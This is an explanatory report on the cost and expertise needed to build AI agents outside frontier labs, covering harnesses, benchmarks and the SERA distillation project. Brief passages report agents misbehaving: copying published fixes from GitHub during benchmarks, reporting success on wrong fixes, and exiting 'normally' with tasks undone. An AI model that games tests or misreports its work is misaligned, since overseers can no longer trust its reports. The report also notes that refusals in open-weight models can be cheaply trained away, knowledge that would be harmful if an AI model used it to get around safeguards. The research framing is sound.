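# The Cost and Expertise Needed to Build Capable AI Agents Outside the Leading Labs

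## What an AI agent is made of and who builds one outside the leading labs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking an action, receiving the result and acting again until the task ends. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent may edit files, run programs, search the web and operate other software for hundreds of steps without human input. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and outsiders can usually use them only through the developer's own service. A much wider range of people build agents around models that somebody else trained, including hobbyists, university groups, ordinary companies, criminals and government units.

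The money, skill and data needed to build a capable agent matter for policy because one way to limit misuse of AI is to restrict who can use the strongest models, for example by vetting customers or delaying release. Such restrictions help much less if someone can build an equally dangerous agent with a weaker model and free software.

### How an agent fixes a bug

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. On its own, the model has no memory between calls and cannot read or change files. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it in a loop. Many papers call this software a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition. Some authors use "scaffold" for what a builder assembles beforehand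 and "harness" for the software that then runs it, but this distinction is hard to maintain because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold as it runs.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one agent round by round as it worked on a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model and ran in an open-source harness called OpenHands. In each round, the harness calls the model once and carries out the action the model returns. The job took 31 rounds.

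The harness must write an opening prompt before the first round. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, a description of the computer and finally the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The Astropy agent spent round 1 planning.

Next it needed a tool to look at some code. A tool is an ordinary function in the harness with a name and a written description. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it outputs text in an agreed format that names the tool and the file, and the harness opens the file and adds the contents to the conversation. *How to Build an Agent* (Ball, 2025) compares this to asking a friend to wink whenever you should raise your arm. The harness can check a request before carrying it out. *Components of A Coding Agent* (Raschka) gives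 typical checks, such as whether the tool exists, whether the file is inside the project, and whether a person must approve first.

In round 10 the agent read the project's test file and wrote a short script to reproduce the bug. It wrote a debugging script in round 17 and ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, also cleaning up its leftover files in round 28. In round 31 it called a tool named "finish" with a summary of the fix, and the loop ended. This division of effort is fairly typical. Across the benchmark's 500 tasks, Bai and colleagues classified about 30% of rounds as exploring code, 34% as editing and 17% as testing.

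The server that runs the model keeps no memory between rounds, as Ball points out, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time. If the opening prompt has *p* tokens and each round adds *k* more, then after *N* rounds the model has read *Np* + *kN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens. For illustration, with a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens added per round, the model reads almost 1.1 million tokens over 31 rounds, although the conversation is only 65,000 tokens long at the last call. Providers reduce the cost by caching, charging much less for text that the model has already processed. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that re-read text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, although each token of new output cost dozens of times as much as a re-read token.

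A conversation can also outgrow the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. Harnesses commonly also keep the full transcript on disk, along with a small working memory of the current task and the important files. This full record of an agent's steps, called its trajectory, can also be used as training data for other models.

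The same loop can be used for more than fixing bugs. In *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python*, Bowne-Anderson argues that an agent able to write code can do many things that people don't think of as programming, and can extend itself to do more.

### What there is to pay for

A builder may face four kinds of cost: training a base model, post-training it, running it, and human labour. Most builders never pay for the first. To train a base model, a developer gathers vast amounts of text and images and processes them on specialised chips. This work is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, so a thousand chips running for 30 days use 720,000 GPU-hours. The resulting model is good at continuing text but still poor at following instructions.

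Post-training is any further training of a base model to improve its skills or behaviour. It teaches the model, among other things, to issue tool requests in the right form. Fine-tuning is a smaller form of post-training that uses fairly few examples, often for one purpose. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some post-training fits a model to a particular harness. For example, Raschka mentions that OpenAI kept a separate GPT-5.3-Codex beside the general GPT-5.3.

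Anyone who starts from an existing model inherits both of these. Someone who downloads the model pays nothing for them, and a customer who pays per token covers a small fraction of their cost. Ball's working code-editing agent takes fewer than 400 lines of code, which is possible because the model is already trained to use tools. A low published cost for "building an agent" therefore normally covers only the last step.

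The remaining costs are running costs, which are hard to forecast. A provider's customers pay per token, while people running a downloaded model pay for chips by the hour, even when the chips are idle. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each task. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many, but the extra tokens did not reliably improve success. Every model's advance estimate of its token use was too low. The harness also affects the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of what token spending measures, cites a case where the cost of one finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses using the same model. In another case, cutting 38% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by almost 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what had been cut.

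Setting up an agent also takes labour. For code, this includes preparing a working copy of each project with the right language version and every dependency, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, call a recurring engineering tax. They also found that being able to run the code helps less than one would expect. Agents in the public records they examined ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, yet forbidding two commercial agents to run project code lowered their success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For one of them, Claude Code, the ban saved more than half the tokens. The tasks were bugs from a well-known benchmark, so the result may not apply to messier work.

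A builder also needs a way to check the output, either a person's time or a verifier, which is an independent automatic check on whether an attempt worked. The agent's own report of success is weak evidence, because between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' wrong fixes in that study had passed the tests the agents chose to run. Tasks that come with a good verifier are much easier to hand over.

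The cost of an agent also includes its failed attempts. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported average model fees of $1.59 per task for an early academic agent, but that average covers only the 286 tasks it solved out of 2,294. If each failure cost between $1.59 and the team's limit of $4, the cost per solved task was between about $13 and $30, excluding salaries. Models and prices have changed enormously since 2024, but cost per attempt still differs from cost per success.

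### Two routes to a model

The first route is the provider's interface. The builder's harness can run anywhere and sends each request over the internet to the company that runs the model. Every request carries the conversation so far, so the provider receives the task, the contents of the files the agent opened and the output of the commands it ran, but it cannot tell from this text who is really using the account. Some customers arrange for "zero data retention", under which the provider processes requests without storing them, and Bolin explains that Codex keeps every request self-contained partly to support these customers. The provider can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw a model, and a government can order it to do so.

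The second route is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses this term rather than "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model. *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025) notes that a model run on the builder's own machines needs no subscription and sends no data to a cloud service. However, the developer cannot monitor its use or recall it, and further training can remove its built-in refusals at little cost. Licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

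Many builders fall between these two cases. They run an open-weight model on rented chips or pay a hosting company to run it. The host can see some of what they do and can end the contract, but they can take the same model file to another host, which no customer of a closed model can do.

The harness itself can leak data. The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI, which makes a harness called Grok Build, as saying it has switched off default data retention and begun deleting the coding data it had kept. xAI also published the harness's code, so people can run it with their own model. Codex users can likewise connect it to any service that accepts the same form of request, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as not tied to a particular model. A builder who loses access to one model can therefore keep the rest of the agent.

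### The builders

A hobbyist working alone mostly needs spare time, and AI now does part of the work. In July 2026 Willison had Claude Fable 5 build a simple coding agent with two prompts, one for a specification and one for the program. A small research team is limited more by money than by skill. The Princeton and Stanford group that built SWE-agent later released *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. But measuring an agent properly takes thousands of runs. Lin and colleagues made 3,000 repair attempts, and their budget still limited them to the first 100 tasks of each benchmark.

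A product company may care less about the fees than about how well the agent suits its project. *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI* describes a team that built an agent on Claude instead of buying a finished tool, because it wanted one adapted to its own project. A company like this pays for engineers and for review, since a wrong change ends up in its product. It has little reason to mind that the model provider knows its identity.

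Criminal groups face nearly the opposite constraints. The best models are cheap for them, but they have to expect a provider to close their account once it notices what they are using it for. They can also tolerate a low success rate when a failed attempt costs only tokens and other people bear the damage from a successful one. A state unit has staff, money and patience, and could buy its own chips. Using a provider's interface would compromise its secrecy, because a company, perhaps a foreign one, would receive its work line by line.

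The last kind of builder is a smaller lab, with perhaps a tenth of a leader's compute. It can do substantial post-training and train its own base models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and worked under US export controls on advanced chips, is the familiar example. Such a lab cannot repeat the leader's largest training run on the leader's schedule. At equal efficiency, a run that occupies the leader's chips for one month would take the smaller lab ten months.

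A hobbyist pays for tokens, a company for staff and a lab for GPU-hours, and the criminal group also risks losing the model halfway through. Because these costs differ in kind, a figure for the cost of an agent is usable only if it comes with the model the builder started from, the costs included and the success rate.

Capability is also hard to compare because, as Gu (2026) points out in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, a published model score measures a model together with its harness, so a gap between two agents may come from either. In April 2026, Raschka suspected that GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, might perform on a par with GPT-5.4 in Codex if given a similar harness, but called the idea speculative. If this is roughly right, limits on frontier models would leave most of an agent's ability widely available. If it is wrong for the hardest tasks, access to those models still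 matters a good deal. Actual cases are needed to settle how much of a capable agent depends on access to a frontier model and how much on inputs that are cheap or already public.

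## How much engineering the software around a model takes

After choosing a model, a builder still needs a harness, and can write one, download one or pay for one. In 2026 several research groups tested how much the harness matters by changing it while keeping the model and the task the same. Its effect depends a good deal on whether one counts tokens used or tasks finished.

### One task in seven harnesses

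*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested every agent on the same task on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The agent had to find a particular problem report, create a branch (a separate line of work on the code), apply a fix the researchers supplied, commit the change, open a request to merge it, and report how many files a certain folder contained. The researchers reset the project before each run. Afterwards, they checked the branch, the changed file, the merge request and the file count rather than relying on the agent's own account.

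The seven harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, qwen-code, Hermes, opencode and two deliberately minimal ones, pi and Tau. Three of the five models were commercial, and the other two were open-weight models that the team ran on its own hardware. The smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters and fits on one workstation. The team also varied whether agents reached GitHub using ordinary command-line programs or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which an outside service gives agents a list of tools. Not every model ran in every harness, and most combinations ran once.

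Of 46 runs, 40 passed all four checks. The median successful run read 14,660 tokens in pi and 288,808 in qwen-code. Qwen3.6-27B finished the job at least once in every harness, and in 10 of its 12 combinations of harness and interface. Its successful runs took from 17,416 tokens, in Tau, to 2,418,828, in Codex with MCP, or 139 times as many. Those two runs differed in interface as well as harness. Among the model's successful command-line runs alone, the highest token count was 17.6 times the lowest. At the study's prices, a typical run of this model cost only about 3 cents, and the run that took the most tokens would have cost roughly 80 cents.

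Most of the spread comes from text that the harness resends in every round, including a description of each tool. Claude Code opens each request with about 22,000 tokens, including descriptions of its 27 built-in tools, so a 20-round task would use about 440,000 tokens on the openings alone. GitHub's MCP server adds 44 more descriptions, and four of the harnesses sent all of them with every request. Hermes sent only seven descriptions, two of them for tools that look up and call the rest. In the 139-fold case, the model also repeated itself over 108 tool calls. The models wrote nearly the same amount of text in each harness. Alier Forment and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a cause, since pi and Tau also differ from the others in ways that nobody measured.

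A single task supports only limited conclusions. The team settled on this one after rejecting a first version as far too easy and a second as impossible for most agents, so a modest model's success is not very surprising. The researchers also supplied the fix, so the agents had to follow a procedure but not diagnose the problem. GitHub has a mature command-line program that models know well, and MCP might work better for a service without one. The evidence for the cost differences is stronger, because repeats of the same combination typically varied 1.5-fold and at most 5.4-fold, far less than the gaps between harnesses. The result therefore shows that a poor harness can make a short, well-specified job many times more expensive, but not that a 27-billion-parameter model is good enough for harder work.

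### Where small models stop

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested that second point more directly. Its 30 tasks all use the same eight tools on a small invented database, so real websites and files can't cause failures. The tasks are split into six tiers of five, each adding one new demand. *AgentFloor* tested 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 in one plain harness, and scored 16,542 runs. The best open-weight model overall was Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters.

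| What the tier demands | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 100% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing a path based on a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining sources that conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Long planning under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60% | 60% |

Gemma matched GPT-5 overall at about a fifteenth of the cost per passed task when it ran on a Mac, or a third on a rented data-centre chip. A much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, was enough for the easiest work, making single tool calls with a success rate reliably above 80%. No open-weight model reliably exceeded 80% on chains of two calls, or 60% in the three hardest tiers.

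The planning tasks require the agent to make around 8 to 12 tool calls while keeping to a set of constraints. Gemma used up its allowed steps in 41% of these runs, and in another 36% it called tools that did not exist. When GPT-5 failed, it usually stopped early, either after a few successful calls or after writing a plan and doing almost nothing. Model size does not fully explain these results, because Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, had a 16% pass rate.

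Changing the harness can fix some of these failures, but none of the changes tested helped in every case. Adding an instruction to call the submission tool took Ministral from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5 on one planning task but had no effect on four other models. An instruction to plan first, then act, then submit made all four models tested with it perform worse. Ministral's score fell by 33 points because the model often wrote a careful plan and then stopped.

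GPT-5's 10% is weak evidence of what the best models can do today, because the planning tier has only five tasks and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is now far behind the frontier. The steep fall within each small model's scores is more informative. A builder with a small model can automate short, structured steps cheaply, but will probably have trouble when the agent must track many conditions at once.

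### What a free harness supplies

Builders no longer have to write the basic agent loop themselves. mini-SWE-agent provides one in which the model does everything through a single tool, the command line. Each command runs independently, so a builder can move the agent into an isolated environment by changing one call. The model doesn't need to support a special tool-request format, so nearly any model will work.

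OpenHands supplies more features. According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), it can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, retry on its own and run explicit verification steps. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps such as Slack and iMessage. Gu notes that it keeps the conversation history and searches it for relevant material. Hermes Agent, another general-purpose harness, looks up tools on demand, as described earlier. Attackers also used OpenClaw and Hermes in 2026, in cases described later.

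These products perform about as well as the leading labs' own. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran seven harnesses on 300 realistic work tasks with up to ten models. The average score was 65.8 out of 100 for Hermes and 65.5 for OpenClaw, against 65.5 for Claude Code and 65.3 for Codex. OpenClaw was the cheapest, at about 15 cents per task. A model can do much better in one harness than another, though. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and only 25.9 in Goose, another free harness, so a builder with a small model should try more than one.

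The builder still has to connect the agent to the tools and data of the actual job, and this step can decide the result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a case from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test environment and 73.4% with a full one. Faults in the connection can also be hard to notice. In the GitHub study, a configuration file passed on the name of a password variable instead of the password, so the service refused every call. The agent kept working and completed part of the task, its bill looked normal, and the problem appeared only in its closing message.

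Checking the results is the larger job, because a free harness has no built-in criteria for when a task is complete. About half the attempts in Harness-Bench earned at least 80% of the available credit, but only a quarter met every requirement. In one task, agents had to collect application documents. An agent running in Hermes downloaded a revised CV, overlooked a declaration that was still valid, and sent the applicant a needless reminder. It then checked its saved files and found nothing wrong, because it never compared them with the original request. Alier Forment and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a repeat run, where Tau opened a merge request and exited normally without creating the branch or applying the fix.

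In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that returns every tool error to the model as text, so a failed command doesn't end the run. It also checks for simple mistakes after each edit to a Python file, sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failures. None of this error handling is hard to program, but leaving it out can hurt performance. Liu and Han traced much of an 8 to 9 point deficit for OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B to replies that hit a length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after such replies, but OpenCode let the run end, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed.

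### A hundred lines against a commercial product

The harness mini-SWE-agent, which has a 100-line core, scored over 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. The same team had put much of its effort on an earlier harness, SWE-agent, into special tools for reading and editing code, but now says newer models make much of this unnecessary. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent by default to compare models.

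Liu and Han compared it with two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, on almost all of these bugs. They ran seven models and repeated many runs without changing anything, to see how much of each difference was luck. They also cut off internet access, since in early runs 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had simply fetched the published fix from GitHub. (Scores from runs with open internet access deserve some suspicion for this reason.)

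None of the three harnesses led consistently across the seven models tested. With Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, Claude Code solved 95.1% of the 391 main tasks that all three harnesses completed, OpenCode 93.4% and mini-SWE-agent 93.1%. On a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 37, and Claude Code solved 36 or 37 depending on the run. On the hard set, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model changed 26%. With a year-old release of Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the hard set.

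How much the choice of harness affected cost depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but 3 to 4 times as much with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash. A small harness isn't always cheaper. Before any work begins, mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens and Claude Code sends 16,600, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took more steps and used the most tokens overall.

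Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That figure is doubtful because it implies that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the two models, which is hardly possible for a harness that resends the conversation. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, looked at longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop of action and result. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has the model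 propose several actions at each step and rate them before carrying one out. To allow for chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison is imperfect because METR's connection to the two products was still rough, and OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 made for Codex that might have done better. People also mostly use these products interactively, but in METR's tests the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply. Still, the result suggests that someone who wants an autonomous agent loses little by starting from a simple loop.

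### Whether the harness or the model decides

Gu argues that once models are good enough, progress on long tasks depends increasingly on the system around them, including its memory, how it selects what the model sees, and how it checks actions. In Gu's view, stronger models will not learn to handle all this themselves, because outdated memory and overly broad permissions are faults of the system that a better model makes rarer but does not remove.

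*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that good harnesses tend to suit one model, take a lot of engineering, and will probably help less as models improve. The researchers kept one simple harness and trained the model instead, which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 3.4% to 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The experiment shows how much training can add to a weak starting point, but it didn't test what a better harness would have added.

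Several results from 2026 support the prediction that gains from the harness shrink as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent on a public leaderboard by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. Fan and colleagues switched parts of a harness on and off. For a 30-billion-parameter model, a running task list added 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and ready-made tools for reading and editing files added 15. A 550-billion-parameter model from the same family did slightly better with the command line alone, at less than half the cost. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores also varied less between harnesses.

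The pattern has clear exceptions. Hu and colleagues found that on open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, stronger models gained from a complex harness while weaker ones could not use it reliably. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores varied by no more than one point across four harnesses. Part of Claude's gap may come from running an Anthropic model in a harness that OpenAI built for its own models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, though these scores are leaderboard entries rather than results of a controlled comparison.

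Memory limits also matter, especially for someone running a model on modest hardware. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave an agent a 20,480-token context window. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the agent stalled. Fan and colleagues found that managing the context added an average of 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window, but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window.

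Gu's argument is strongest on permissions and reliability, which pass rates hardly measure. In controlled comparisons, the model affects which tasks an agent can finish more than the harness does. Liu and Han cite one benchmark where scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. Most of these tests concern ordinary programming, and this report discusses harness changes in computer security tests later.

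When a better harness helps, an outsider can usually get it without a large engineering team. Hu and colleagues added five common features to mini-SWE-agent, including file tools, a task list and sub-agents. This raised the scores of two strong open-weight models by 7.4 and 6.2 points on a benchmark of writing whole programs, which was most of the advantage of a full product. No similar gain has been found for the long planning tasks in AgentFloor, where each change to the instructions or limits helped one model at most. A builder who needs that ability will probably have to find a better model or train one.

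## SERA, a coding agent trained for $2,000

Builders can train a downloaded model further if it doesn't meet their needs. This used to be work for large teams because it usually meant running thousands of attempts at programming tasks and testing every result. In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, released SERA, a coding agent trained without these tests. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) put the total cost of its data and training at $2,000.

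The team started with 32 GPUs and Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without further training, Qwen 3-32B solves 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs described earlier. SERA-32B solves 49.5% with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000.

### Training data from working code

The team trained SERA by distillation, which means it learned to reproduce the trajectories of stronger "teacher" models. The teachers were GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, open-weight models with 110 and 357 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. The trajectories are synthetic, meaning a model produced both the tasks and the work on them.

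The process starts with a working codebase. A program picks a random function and one of 51 common bug types, and the teacher receives a prompt stating that there is a bug of this type related to the function. Usually there is no such bug, but the teacher explores the code anyway and finds something to change, such as a missing check or inaccurate documentation. The result is a patch, P1, which lists the lines to add and remove.

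The teacher then writes up this change as a request of the sort programmers post on GitHub. Next it goes back to the original code and, with only the request to go on, tries to make the same change again. This gives a second patch, P2. Shen and colleagues compare the two line by line:

r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

The score r is the fraction of lines in the first patch that also appear in the second. If the first patch has 10 lines and the second contains 6 of them, r is 0.6. Extra lines in the second patch don't lower the score, so r would still be 0.6 if that patch also had 40 unrelated lines. The team calls a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0. Even a hard-verified patch may be wrong, because r = 1 means only that the teacher made the same change twice.

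The method can produce a lot of data from little code. Dettmers (2026), a co-author, calculates in a blog post that 1,000 functions and 51 bug types can yield 51,000 trajectories. The team generated more than 200,000 trajectories from 121 codebases.

### Why the tests could go

SWE-smith, an earlier synthetic-data method that costs more than SERA, inserts a bug that makes a test fail, has the teacher model fix the bug, and keeps the trajectory if the test then passes. This requires a working copy of every project and is limited to projects with good tests.

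To test whether checking helped, Shen and colleagues trained models on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories with different minimum values of r, from 0 to 1. The scores were about the same. They explain that a model mainly learns from a trajectory how to search a codebase and turn a request into an edit, which it can learn even if the edit is wrong. The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more. Deleting it and keeping only the tool calls lowered the student's score from 41% to 23%.

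The result on checking is a little tentative. The statistical test for a difference gave p = 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it covered few training runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Shen and colleagues also suspect that correct examples matter more once a student model has the basic skills, but they couldn't test this at their scale.

Work at NVIDIA gives some support to that suspicion. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could not run the project's code. The model scored 57.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on another 13,000 trajectories, in which the teacher could run code, raised the score to 62.2%. The team kept trajectories in this second set even when the teacher failed the task, so the gain came from seeing how code behaves when it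 runs, not from filtering out wrong answers.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent more on *daVinci-Env*, about $1.47 million in total. Building 45,320 test environments cost $891,000, and producing and selecting trajectories cost $576,000. Their model of the same size scored 62.4%, almost exactly what the NVIDIA team got. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of NVIDIA's approach, because its 13,000 trajectories relied on environments that other groups had already built.

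### What the money bought

Forty GPU-days are 960 GPU-hours, so $2,000 implies a price of about $2.08 per hour. The detailed accounts in the SERA paper assume $2 per hour for an H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre chip, which gives $1,920. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a project on mathematical proofs, cites higher cloud prices of $5.29 to $6.35 per hour in November 2026 for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. At those rates, 960 hours would cost between $5,100 and $6,100.

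It is also unclear which result the $2,000 paid for. The detailed accounts attach the $1,920 to matching DeepSWE, an earlier agent that scored 42.2%. The model that scored 49.5% learned from 25,224 trajectories by GLM-4.6. At the paper's own price of 17 cents each, data and training together, that comes to about $4,300. For the cheaper teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, Shen and colleagues list the cost of each result when the team runs the teacher on its own chips:

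| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified, 32,000-token window | Data and training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% | $75 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | $280 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | $560 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $2,987 |

According to this table, an agent trained for $2,000 scores about 45%. Training on the first 400 trajectories raises the untrained model's score by 9 points, while the last 8,600 add fewer than 3.

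Shen and colleagues fitted these results with the curve y = c − a·x^(−b), where y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars and c is the ceiling that the score approaches, here about 70%. They used it to estimate the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral that scores 50.0% with the shorter window. The paper's introduction gives $9,000, but its appendix gives $7,000 if one pays Z.ai to run the teacher and $15,000 if one runs it oneself. Ai2's release announcement, *Open Coding Agents* (2026), gives $12,000. All these estimates extend the curve well past the largest run, so probably only their order of magnitude is reliable. With the longer window, Devstral-Small-2 still scored higher than SERA-32B, at 59.1% to 54.2%.

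### How large the savings were

SERA's best-known claims are that it was 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks during training and receives a reward when it succeeds. A weak model usually fails, so much of the computing teaches it little, and every attempt needs its own isolated copy of a project. SkyRL-Agent, a system of this kind, used 4,601 GPU-hours, worth $9,202, to reach 39.4%. SERA's estimated cost for the same score, based on the fitted curve, is $352.

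SWE-smith spent about $3,400 to reach a score of 32.6%, compared with an estimated $60 for SERA. SWE-smith used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its teacher, which brought its cost to 52 cents per trajectory, compared with 19 cents for SERA. The rest of the saving comes from SERA needing fewer trajectories to reach a given score.

Both multiples probably overstate SERA's savings. The $60 is less than the cost of SERA's smallest measured run, and its measured result nearest to SkyRL-Agent's cost $560, which would make the saving 16-fold. SWE-smith's score also comes from an older base model, Qwen 2.5. With the same base model, teacher and number of trajectories, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. That is a solid improvement, but much of the 57-fold saving must come from better free models. SkyRL-Agent had no teacher, while SERA used one that Z.ai had already paid to train.

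### What the price leaves out

Dettmers began working on coding agents in August 2024, 17 months before SERA's release. The team first tried two other approaches, teaching searching and editing as separate skills and inserting artificial bugs into code. For long stretches, Ethan Shen, an intern new to the field, did most of the work. The team dropped the tests partly because one person could not build and maintain the infrastructure for them. By the end, the team had one researcher, two engineers and two advisors, and its hardware had grown to 96 GPUs. A few weeks of one person's salary would exceed the $2,000 training cost.

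Nobody has published the total cost of computing. At the paper's rate of 13 cents per trajectory, generating the 200,000 trajectories that the team released would cost about $26,000, not including training. As an upper limit, running the original 32 GPUs nonstop for a year would cost about $560,000 at $2 per GPU per hour.

Other projects have reported their compute use more fully. *It's All Training* (2026), which built a synthetic dataset for small language models, used 16,044 GPU-hours, 62% of them on exploratory work rather than the final data. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 100 experiments to choose its training data, each with a 160 GPU-hour training run. That is at least 16,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at SERA's rate. *daVinci-Prover* reports using 23,040 GPU-hours, worth $122,000 to $146,000, to run the teacher model alone, including failed attempts,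 discarded output and idle time.

The largest cost left out of the $2,000 is that of training the models SERA started from. Alibaba paid to train Qwen 3-32B and Z.ai paid to train both teacher models, but Shen and colleagues don't say how much any of them cost. For a rough sense of scale, *It's All Training* cites 7.2 × 10^23 arithmetic operations for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with a quarter of Qwen 3-32B's parameters. At the chip efficiency that paper assumes for its own work, this is about a million GPU-hours, or $2 million at SERA's price per GPU-hour.

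Ai2 released its code, data and models, so someone who only wants to repeat the work can skip the failed experiments and pay close to the published price. A team that wants an agent for a task with no published recipe should expect costs closer to Ai2's actual spending. Both depend on companies that give away models worth millions of dollars.

### The teacher as a ceiling

A student model trained this way rarely outperforms its teacher by much. It learns to imitate the teacher's actions, including its mistakes, and the training data contains few good examples of anything the teacher cannot do. The student of GLM-4.5-Air scored 46.6%, compared with its teacher's 50.5%, and the student of GLM-4.6 scored 49.5%, compared with 60.8%. With small amounts of data, the two teachers were equally useful, so a builder on a tight budget gains little from using the stronger one.

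A similar limit appeared in *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Alibaba used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The team raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of tool use, such as handling flight bookings, from 23.8 to 47.4. A larger model, which itself scored 52.0, wrote the practice tasks, played the customers and graded the results. The team kept a new tool-use task only if a strong model could solve it. It stopped after three rounds because the models being trained were already close to the larger model and further gains looked small.

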